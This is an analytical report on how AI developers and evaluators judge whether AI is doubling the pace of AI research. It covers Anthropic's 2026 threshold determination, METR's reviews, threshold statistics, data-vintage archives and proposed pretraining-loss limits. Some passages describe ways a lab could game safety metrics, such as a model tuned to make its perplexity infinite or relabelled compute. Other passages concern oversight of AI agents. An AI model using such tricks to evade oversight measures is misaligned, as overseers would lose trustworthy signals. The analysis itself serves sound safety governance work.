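- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined
- publish its progress in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews

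Some of this is already under way. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the planned security projects.

In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including security against well-resourced state hackers and safeguards that even the chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic does not commit to adopting them on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

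The clearest new duty is external review, which Anthropic must arrange whenever a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need. The reviewers receive an almost unredacted report and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

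Anthropic's commitment to delay development applies in only two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model above the threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Such evidence would be hard to get while OpenAI's best models are close behind on the ECI. Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety measures, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model above the threshold has contained the risk.

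### From "not yet" to "met"

Well before November, Anthropic found it difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it wanted. The model had saturated many of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's case then rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

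METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and asked for more leading indicators, which change before benchmark scores do.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in mid-August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. Its leading indicators were close to the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration but was not slowing development broadly.

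Statements about the threshold then followed quickly. Several come from the filings that Anthropic made with US regulators before selling shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Anthropic publicly reports that AI has not yet accelerated its research by a factor of 2 | Evidence up to 15 July |
| 26 October | Anthropic's first filing warns that it might recognise an acceleration only afterwards | The future |
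| 2 November | An amended filing adds that this has already happened, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | The past and the near future |
| 5 November | METR judges it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July | Evidence up to 15 July |
| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 states that Anthropic does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | One model |
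| 10 November | A second amendment states that Anthropic has met the threshold | Expected models and the overall rate of progress |

These statements can all be true. The August report and the November determination use evidence from dates almost four months apart. The system card covers one model, while a rate of progress describes a series of models. Zinner makes this point about the documents of 9 and 10 November, which otherwise seem to contradict each other. The determination also rests on what Anthropic expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones.

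The policy's rule on external review applies to a model that crosses the threshold, but an acceleration can cross it without any particular model crossing it. Anthropic could therefore read the rule as not yet applying to Mythos 5.2, although that reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

METR's 5 November finding is also milder than it sounds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

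### The criticism and Anthropic's case

The August report attracts the most specific criticism. One of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* quotes Anthropic's comment in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public version gave no sign of this. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either figure.

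Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because METR had found that the pace had roughly doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI. Cotra's summary of the policy leaves out the comparison with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. On a strict reading, METR's central estimates don't meet that part of the test. Cotra's conclusion is still reasonable on a looser reading, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later on different grounds.

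A broader complaint is that developers write, interpret and can change these thresholds. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Version 3.4, which took effect one week before the date the August report covers, narrowed the threshold. Under the new wording, Anthropic would not have crossed it if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

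Anthropic's published reason is that the threshold should detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady overall rate is not strong evidence of that. This reasoning is coherent, and Mowshowitz considers the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. But a change that makes a threshold harder to cross deserves more scrutiny when the indicator is already near it than it would have a year earlier. Outsiders could judge the change better if Anthropic published its assessment under both the old and new wordings.

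Anthropic's strongest argument is that a rule based on observed scores would always trigger late, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Allowing an expected doubling to count avoids this delay. It also led Anthropic to declare the threshold met when it could have cited the 1.9 figure and kept waiting.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because the filing does not name the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or when it should appear. The forecasts in METR's report are also redacted, so no later revision could show that the determination was mistaken. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic's other reason was the risk of speeding up competitors. That is a real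 safety concern, but it applies more to the methods behind a prediction than to a single predicted score for a named date.

### Deciding when the estimate is close to the line

METR would not have been surprised by a true ratio of 1.3 or 3. It did not give a probability for this range, but suppose that it is a 90% interval and that the uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale (a lognormal distribution). The standard deviation of the logarithm is then

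σ = (ln 3 − ln 1.3) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.254

If m is the median estimate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is

P = Φ(ln(m/2) / σ)

P is 42% with a median of 1.9, 48% with a median of 1.97, and 50% with a median of 2. Revising the median from 1.9 to 2 would change a yes-or-no verdict but raise P by only eight percentage points.

Whether to act at 42% depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm imposes safeguards that the situation did not yet call for, at a cost F. A missed crossing leaves them out when they are needed, at a cost M. Acting is better when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, which means

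P > F / (F + M)

At 42%, acting is the better choice if a missed crossing is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems true for most of what Anthropic's policy requires. Better logs, stronger security and an outside review take money and staff time, but they would be useful even if the true ratio were 1.6. A missed crossing could leave the company's AI systems doing much of its research with too little oversight while their abilities were improving fastest.

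The answer is less clear for a long delay in releasing or training models. If a false alarm were four times as harmful as a missed crossing, Anthropic should not begin the delay until P reached 80%, at a median estimate of about 2.5. One threshold is therefore a poor fit for safeguards that impose very different burdens. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

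### Margins, persistence and reversals

A **safety margin** puts the trigger below the level that matters. If a missed crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once P reaches 20%. With the same σ, P reaches 20% at a measured ratio of about 1.6.

A **persistence rule** triggers only when several estimates in a row are above the threshold. This table gives the chance that different rules will trigger if each estimate has the error calculated above.

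| Rule | True ratio 1.5 | True ratio 2.0 | True ratio 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate of at least 2.0 | 13% | 50% | 81% |
| One estimate of at least 1.6 | 40% | 81% | 96% |
| Two estimates of at least 2.0, independent errors | 2% | 25% | 66% |
| Two estimates of at least 2.0, errors with a correlation of 0.8 | 8% | 40% | 74% |

Lowering the trigger to 1.6 catches nearly every case where the true ratio is 2.5, but it triples the false alarms when the true ratio is 1.5. Requiring two estimates reduces false alarms but misses more of the cases where the true ratio is 2.5. The benefit depends heavily on whether the errors are independent, and successive estimates of Anthropic's pace would share most of their models, tests and assumptions. The last row is therefore more realistic than the one above it.

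Waiting for a second estimate is also riskier when progress is fast. At 29 AECI points a year, capability rises another seven points in three months, which would have taken about six months at the old pace. A better persistence rule would require different kinds of evidence to agree at one time, such as an index, an internal measure of research progress and a controlled test of how much AI helps, because they are less likely to share the same errors.

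Anthropic's policy requires the baseline rate to persist across three model generations but sets no minimum period for the faster rate. Both choices make the threshold easier to cross, because a short burst of past progress cannot raise the baseline, and a short burst now can count as the doubling.

**Reversal rules** set whether a developer can remove safeguards when a later estimate contradicts the one that triggered them. Suppose the developer may remove them whenever the estimate falls below 2. If the true ratio is exactly 2, each new estimate has a 50% chance of allowing removal, so the safeguards could come and go without any change in the models. If the safeguards must stay in place once triggered, repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. With a true ratio of 1.5, the chance of at least one false alarm is 13% with one estimate and 34% with three independent estimates.

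A compromise is to use a lower threshold for removing safeguards than for adding them. If Anthropic added them at 2.0 and removed them only below 1.6, each new estimate would have a 19% chance of falling below 1.6 when the true ratio was 2. The developer should also distinguish a corrected estimate from a slowdown. If a revision shows that progress in 2026 was only 1.7 times the baseline, the original trigger was a mistake. If the figure for 2026 holds but progress slows in 2027, the trigger was right, and the case for keeping the safeguards depends on what the existing models can do.

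Anthropic's policy has no numerical margin or rule for reversals. Counting an expected doubling works somewhat like a margin because it lets the company act early, but the size of that margin depends on how far ahead Anthropic looks and how certain it needs to be. If the ratio were 1.7 in a later Risk Report, the policy would not settle whether the determination of 10 November still stood.

### A recession threshold that uses early data

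The Sahm rule, a well-known threshold in economics, is more clearly defined. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in 2019 as a way to start stimulus payments automatically when a recession begins. The rule takes the average US unemployment rate over the latest three months and subtracts the lowest such average from the previous 12 months. A difference of at least 0.5 percentage points signals a recession.

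The rule addresses several of the problems above. Averaging over three months works like a persistence rule, and the half-point threshold allows for ordinary fluctuations. The baseline also updates by a fixed formula, so nobody has to decide which past period to compare against.

The rule's data are also unusually stable. Statisticians revise the national unemployment rate only through small seasonal adjustments, normally once a year. Even so, the St. Louis Fed publishes two versions of the indicator, one calculated from the rates available in each month and the other from the latest data. Anyone can therefore test the rule on the data available at the time, a test that the index of leading indicators failed. On revised data, the rule had identified every US recession since 1970, usually within a few months of its start.

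In July 2024 the Sahm rule gave a recession signal that turned out to be wrong. Unemployment had been 4.0% in May and 4.1% in June, and the first published figure for July was 4.3%, which made the three-month average 4.13%. The lowest average in the comparison period was 3.6%, so the indicator was 0.53. A July rate of 4.2% would have put it exactly at the 0.5 threshold. The real-time indicator rose slightly in August and fell below 0.5 in October, while the economy kept growing.

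The measure had crossed the line for a reason the rule was not designed to detect, and this was a bigger problem than faulty data. Sahm had warned that an unusually large inflow of workers, partly from immigration, could raise unemployment without the layoffs typical of a recession. Anthropic's conditions on attribution and further acceleration are meant to prevent the same mistake, but they replace a calculation anyone can repeat with judgements that outsiders mostly cannot check.

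The US has had only about eight recessions since 1970, but that was enough to test the Sahm rule. There is no confirmed case of AI research accelerating itself, so developers cannot choose a margin by checking how often past signals were right.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research. OpenAI's are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's are in version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

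| Developer and threshold | What it requires | Depends on a historical rate of progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement of staff | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers | No |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Twice the expected rate and the fastest earlier extended rate | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | A benefit like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No, but it needs a 2024 baseline for researchers |
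| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Only the second option |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | No |

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress at five times its 2024 rate, a fixed baseline, sustained for several months. Progress is measured in model generations, such as the step from o1 to o3. Revisions to the measure are unlikely to decide whether OpenAI has crossed the threshold, because an estimate of twice the 2024 rate would have to be too low by a factor of 2.5. A high threshold also suits the consequence, since OpenAI has committed to halting further development at that level until it has specified adequate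 safeguards. But a developer progressing at four times its 2024 rate would still be below it. OpenAI does not rely on the measured rate alone, which it labels a lagging indicator. The threshold can also be met by a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI labels a leading indicator.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's threshold gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while the September version refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. Revising an estimate from 1.9 to 2.0 times the historical rate therefore has no automatic effect. But the company could also regard 1.5 as substantial or 2.5 as insufficient, and choose the historical period after seeing the results.

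## Ways to record, estimate and choose measures under revision

A company that picks its historical baseline after seeing the results is hard to challenge unless somebody kept the earlier results. Keeping them is easy, and US central bankers have done it for economic data for decades. Estimating how much a new score will change is harder, and so is finding a measure that changes less and still tracks capability.

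### What an archive of vintages must hold

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs FRED, a public database of economic statistics, and a companion archive called ALFRED. Whenever a series in FRED changes, ALFRED keeps the previous version, as The FRED Blog's *FRASER turns 20* (2024) explains. Each value has start and end dates for the period when it was the current figure. In FRED's example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a US unemployment rate of 5.3% for January 1990 on 2 February 1990 and changed it to 5.4% on 8 March 1996, so a search of ALFRED for the data as of 1993 returns 5.3%. According to FRED's *Real-Time Periods*, the names of series and sources also have these dates because they can change.

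A capability archive could use the same design. These invented records describe one model whose time horizon falls from 5.0 to 4.0 hours:

| Horizon | Current from | Current until | Task suite | Model settings | Code version | Reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 hours | 1 Feb 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 3a | High effort, 8 million tokens | 12 | First release |
| 4.0 hours | 15 Aug 2026 | – | 3b | High effort, 8 million tokens | 12 | Two faulty tasks removed |

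Because the publisher never overwrites a row, a reader can rebuild the chart for any past date by taking the row that was current for each model on that date. The remaining columns let a reader classify the change. Here the settings and code stayed the same, so the whole one-hour change came from the tasks. If the token limit had gone up instead, the change would not be a revision.

The archive should also hold the result of every attempt at every task, because nobody can apply a new formula to old models without those results. Evaluators can publish passes and failures without revealing the tasks.

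METR comes fairly close to this. Its time-horizon page keeps version 1.0 beside version 1.1, links to the code and raw data, and has a dated list of updates. But as of May 2026, that list mostly named the models METR had added. The 3 March entry mentions the corrected mistake but not the old values. The January switch to version 1.1 has no entry, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is listed as an addition in both November 2025 and February 2026, with no explanation. A patient analyst can fill some of these gaps. For example, METR disclosed the faulty setting in its code, so anyone can restore it and approximately recompute the February horizons.

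Older ECI values are available mainly in dated analyses. The table Epoch AI published with its December 2025 analysis gives each model's score, interval, release date and versions, so it is in effect a vintage. Epoch AI's *Changelog* covers a separate database of AI models, and its three entries describe changes to fields and documentation.

Without a complete archive, even Epoch AI's analysts have had to combine ECI scores from different versions of the index. For the April 2026 comparison of growth curves, they took most scores from current data but added a GPT-3.5 score calculated for an earlier analysis. The index refits all its scores together, so that score was on a slightly different scale. It was also the earliest point in the series, where an error affects the slope most.

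Publishers have to start archiving early. The FRED Blog notes that not all statistical agencies keep old vintages on their websites, and that ALFRED usually starts collecting vintages only once FRED adds a series. In the blog's example of what an archive can show, the change in US employment for January 2008 did not become positive until the vintage of 4 February 2011, three years later.

A good archive also keeps plain mistakes, because anyone studying a past decision needs the figures that were available at the time. For example, the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index showed a 300% spike on 6 January 2021, which its publishers corrected the next day, according to The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?*

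### Overlap runs

An archive shows that a trend changed, but not how much of the change came from revised scores and how much from new models. To separate the two, the publisher needs an overlap run, which scores the same models with both the old and new methods.

Suppose an evaluator scored four models on an old suite, then introduced a new suite together with two new models. The evaluator also ran the two new models on the old suite, a step many would skip. The scores below count doublings of the time horizon from a common starting point.

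| Month of release | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| New suite | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

The old published trend, a line through the first four models on the old suite, rises by 2.0 doublings a year. The new trend, a line through all six models on the new suite, rises by 3.0. To separate the effect of revised scores from the effect of new models, the evaluator fits a line through the original four models on the new suite, which gives 2.4 doublings a year. Revised scores therefore account for 0.4 doublings a year of the increase, and the two new models account for 0.6.

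The split depends on the order. If the evaluator first adds the new models on the old suite, the trend still rises to 2.4, but the new models account for 0.4 of the rise and the revised scores for 0.6. Either order is valid, because the two suites' scores differ most for the newest models and both causes contribute to that difference. The best practice is to publish both splits or their average. When the new models are too strong for the old suite to measure, only the split that revises the scores first is possible.

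Some overlap runs take little extra work. METR (2026) showed the effect of its March 2026 correction by calculating every model's horizon with both the old and new settings, using attempts it already had. A new task suite takes more work because the old models have to attempt the new tasks. A full evaluation by METR takes about 1,000 runs, so evaluating ten old models would take about 10,000. A single evaluation should need only a day, but in practice it takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks and reviewers have to check suspicious passes.

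Evaluators can save money by rerunning only some of the old models, but they should pick models from the whole range of ability. METR's correction raised the time horizons of weak models and lowered those of strong ones, so rerunning only three strong models would have made it look as if every horizon should fall. Evaluators also need to rerun the models before developers withdraw them.

### Modelling the revisions

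If a publisher has kept many vintages, an analyst can use past revisions to estimate how a new score will change. Jacobs and van Norden (2011) set out a general way to do this in *Modeling Data Revisions*. For one model's score in vintage k, a simple version is

yₖ = c + nₖ + eₖ

Here yₖ is the published score, c is the true value, nₖ is the news still to come after vintage k, and eₖ is the noise. A second equation describes how true values develop:

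c = a + gt + u

where t is the release date, g is the rate of progress and u is the model's distance from the trend. Statisticians call this pair a state-space model, because one equation describes a hidden state and the other describes how it produces the data. An algorithm called the Kalman filter then works out the best estimate of c from all the vintages.

If there is only noise, the estimate for a new model is

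estimate = trend forecast + K × (published score − trend forecast)

K = Var(u) / [Var(u) + Var(e)]

Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 6 hours and the published value is 12 hours, one doubling higher. If u and e both have a standard deviation of half a doubling, K is 0.5 and the best estimate is half a doubling above the trend, or 8.5 hours. If more test runs halved the standard deviation of e, K would rise to 0.8 and the estimate to 10.4 hours. If the revisions were pure news, the best estimate would be the published 12 hours.

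This adjustment can hide an acceleration in progress, because the first few models after the speed-up will lie above the old trend and the formula attributes part of that gap to luck. Analysts who test for acceleration should therefore use the unadjusted scores or let g change over time.

Jacobs and van Norden also allow for "spillovers", errors that affect neighbouring observations in the same vintage, and they drop the usual assumption that the true value becomes known after a few revisions. Both features would suit capability series, because METR's coding mistake was a spillover and a model's true horizon never becomes known.

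Kishor and Koenig (2012) offer a simpler method in *VAR Estimation and Forecasting When Data Are Subject to Revision*. It assumes that after some fixed delay, the published figures are efficient, so later revisions are unpredictable. It doesn't matter whether the earlier revisions were news or noise. A stripped-down version for a single series, with first releases p and figures f published after the delay, has two equations:

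fₜ = a + F fₜ₋₁ + uₜ

fₜ − pₜ = b + d pₜ + wₜ

The analyst fits the first equation only to periods old enough to have an f, and the second to past revisions. The analyst then uses the second equation to estimate the later value of the newest first release, and puts that estimate into the first equation to forecast the next period. With b = 1.5 and d = −0.5, a first release of 5% growth gives an estimate of 4%. If a = 0 and F = 0.8, the forecast for the next quarter is 3.2%, compared with 4.0% using the raw figure.

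Neither method is ready for use on capability series. The first has nine unknowns, made up of the news and noise variances at three stages of revision, plus the trend. A dozen models with two published scores each supply only 24 numbers, many of which share the same errors. Croushore and Stark had vintages for every quarter since 1965, while METR's time horizon has about six vintages. Kishor and Koenig's method also needs figures that settle after a known delay, and METR changes its task suite too often for that.

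Evaluators can already use a smaller version. They can measure part of the noise by repeating runs and resampling tasks, put that value into the formula for K, and leave out the rest of the revision process. The result will understate the uncertainty because it leaves out future changes of method, but it will usually be better than taking the newest score at face value.

### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

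Another approach is to choose a measure that needs fewer revisions. The most prominent recent proposal is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for developers to compare their models by pretraining loss.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. To measure its loss, testers give it text it has not seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

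loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, and has measured it on internal code kept out of training from GPT-3.5 onwards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

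Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The proposed "common limits" would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

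Loss avoids several sources of revision because it needs no human completion times, anchor models or changing list of benchmarks. It also gives a fine-grained result without running an agent for hours, and it has stayed useful while many benchmarks saturated (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

Still, a less obvious break in the series can come from the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because loss is an average per token. Suppose two labs test equally good models on the same 1,000 characters of code, and one tokenizer produces 250 tokens while the other produces 320. If each model's total loss is 200, the averages are 0.80 and 0.625. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to a fixed limit. Dividing total loss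 by characters instead gives 0.2 for both models in the example and removes this particular problem.

The same thing can happen within one company's series. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss would look 5% worse for the same quality of prediction. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. OpenAI also admits that its sample of unseen text is small.

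Even a perfectly measured loss is hard to convert into a measure of progress, because some next tokens are unpredictable and nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining avoidable loss if that minimum is 0.6, but 13% if it is 0.3. Pachocki lists the unknown minimum among the proposal's difficulties.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. According to The Rupture Brief and Lorica, they concern comparisons between labs, reinforcement learning, and the research that labs could do while they wait.

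First, each lab measures loss on its own private code, so the scales do not match. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. That is probably true of the first version, but later versions would need fresh text, since old text tends to leak into training data. Each change would also need an overlap run, which would be cheap if labs kept their old pretrained models.

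The second drawback is more serious. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of capability afterwards. Three OpenAI models show how much:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's internal index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |

The loss stayed the same while capability rose by 22 points. That is about a year and a half of progress at the 15 points a year METR found for Anthropic's models before October 2025. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would give labs a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

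In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did (95% interval 35 to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. If it also held for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for those models, especially once a limit pushed every lab to concentrate on the later stages of training.

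The third drawback is that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call these unused methods an overhang. If someone stole the methods, or a lab applied them all at once when the limit ended, much of the delay would disappear. They also point out that a lab could cheat with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler versions might get past them. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit if an independent body judged compliance.

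Kaplan's counterproposal includes embedding outside evaluators in the labs, an idea that neither OpenAI's proposal nor a later essay by its leaders mentions. These evaluators could look at reinforcement learning, unreleased models and research methods together, so a lab could not escape the limit by moving its effort from one stage to another. However, their verdict would rest partly on judgement and on evidence that others can't see. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic is the nearest precedent.

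The two proposals complement each other more than the exchange suggests. Loss on a shared test would give embedded evaluators one number that outsiders could follow over time, and the evaluators could catch what loss doesn't measure. Pachocki acknowledges a drawback of publishing the curves, which is that they show competitors where OpenAI stands.

### Frozen tests and training compute

A frozen test uses the same tasks, settings and scoring rule forever, so only random variation can change a model's score. But it keeps every faulty question and still saturates. The meaning of a high score can also change if developers train on the test or on similar problems. Claude Opus 4.6's high scores on METR's public tasks raised suspicions of such training, which the scores alone could not confirm or rule out. Private tasks reduce this risk, but outsiders cannot check them for errors.

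Training compute is even more stable, because the number of operations used to train a model does not change once training ends. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it gives developers of models with such capabilities extra duties to assess and reduce risks. If a developer keeps the total secret, outsiders may revise their estimates of it, but the developer can count it.

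The capability developers can get from a given amount of compute changes over time. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. After three years, a developer would need only 10^25 / 27, or about 4 × 10^23 operations, to match a model that once needed 10^25. That model would be far below the threshold. The threshold would still cover models trained with more compute, but it would no longer correspond to the level of capability that lawmakers had in mind.

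A count of training operations also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer questions. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in several jurisdictions relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI. The AI Act does let the European Commission change the threshold and designate models below it, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is not so capable. Compute works best as an easily applied first filter for deciding where regulators should look more closely.

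The conversion rate between two measures can drift in the same way. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, that rate implies a doubling time of 4.3 months. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, which implies about 4.2 points per doubling. The difference is within the uncertainty of both trends, but anyone who converts scores with the old figure should recheck it after each change of method.

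### Measuring the work inside the labs

Anthropic proposed a different set of measures on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes three:

- how much AI research and development AI itself carries out
- how well people oversee AI agents, which may hand parts of a job to dozens of other agents
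- how the company divides its computing power between different kinds of work

Anthropic already takes these measurements and published its methods so that other labs could do the same. The measurements describe the process that produces new models, so they may give earlier warning than benchmark scores. They also remain useful when a test saturates.

The first two depend on definitions that will probably change. Anthropic distinguishes work in which AI collaborates with people from work in which it leads, for example by choosing the direction of research. As habits change, staff may stop noticing decisions they would once have counted as their own. An overlap run would help here too, with reviewers classifying the same sample of past projects under the old and new definitions.

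Computing power is easier to verify, as Anthropic notes, but someone still has to decide what each job was for. A company could lower its reported capabilities share from 66% to 56% by relabeling 10% of its compute from capabilities research to safety, without changing what it does. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. This makes cheating harder but may discourage some safety research.

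Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log each job's purpose, user, model, data and hours of chip time, and let auditors check the log. They estimate that with extra auditing, the error could stay around 6% even if a company tried to cheat. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of compute for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. Auditors could hardly miss a change that large with a 6% error, but a cut of a few points would be much harder to confirm.

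### What is in use and what it costs

| Practice | Status in December 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete archive of vintages | Standard for US economic data, partial for METR and the ECI | Staff time, and old mistakes stay visible |
| Recalculating old models with a new formula | METR did this in March 2026 | A few days of analysis |
| Rerunning old models on new tasks | METR has done this for some models | One to two weeks of work per model |
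| State-space models of revisions | In use in economics, untested on the main AI series | Years of waiting for enough vintages |
| Publishing pretraining loss | OpenAI and Anthropic have published curves | Competitors learn how good each lab's pretraining is |
| A common limit on loss | Proposed | Delayed models, and possibly more reliance on reinforcement learning |
| Embedded evaluators | Proposed as a general practice, with METR's work at Anthropic as a partial example | Access to trade secrets, and months of expert time |
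| Training-compute threshold | Law in the EU | Cheap to apply, but its meaning drifts |
| Anthropic's three measurements | Anthropic takes them, and proposes them for other labs | Logging, auditing and disclosure of research priorities |

Labs can give up less secrecy by committing to a number now and revealing it later. A lab writes its forecasts or scores in a file, adds some random characters so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changing a single digit in the file would produce a different hash. When the numbers are no longer sensitive, the lab releases the file and anyone can check that it matches the hash. METR's redacted table of predicted scores for Anthropic's models would have been a good candidate for this method.
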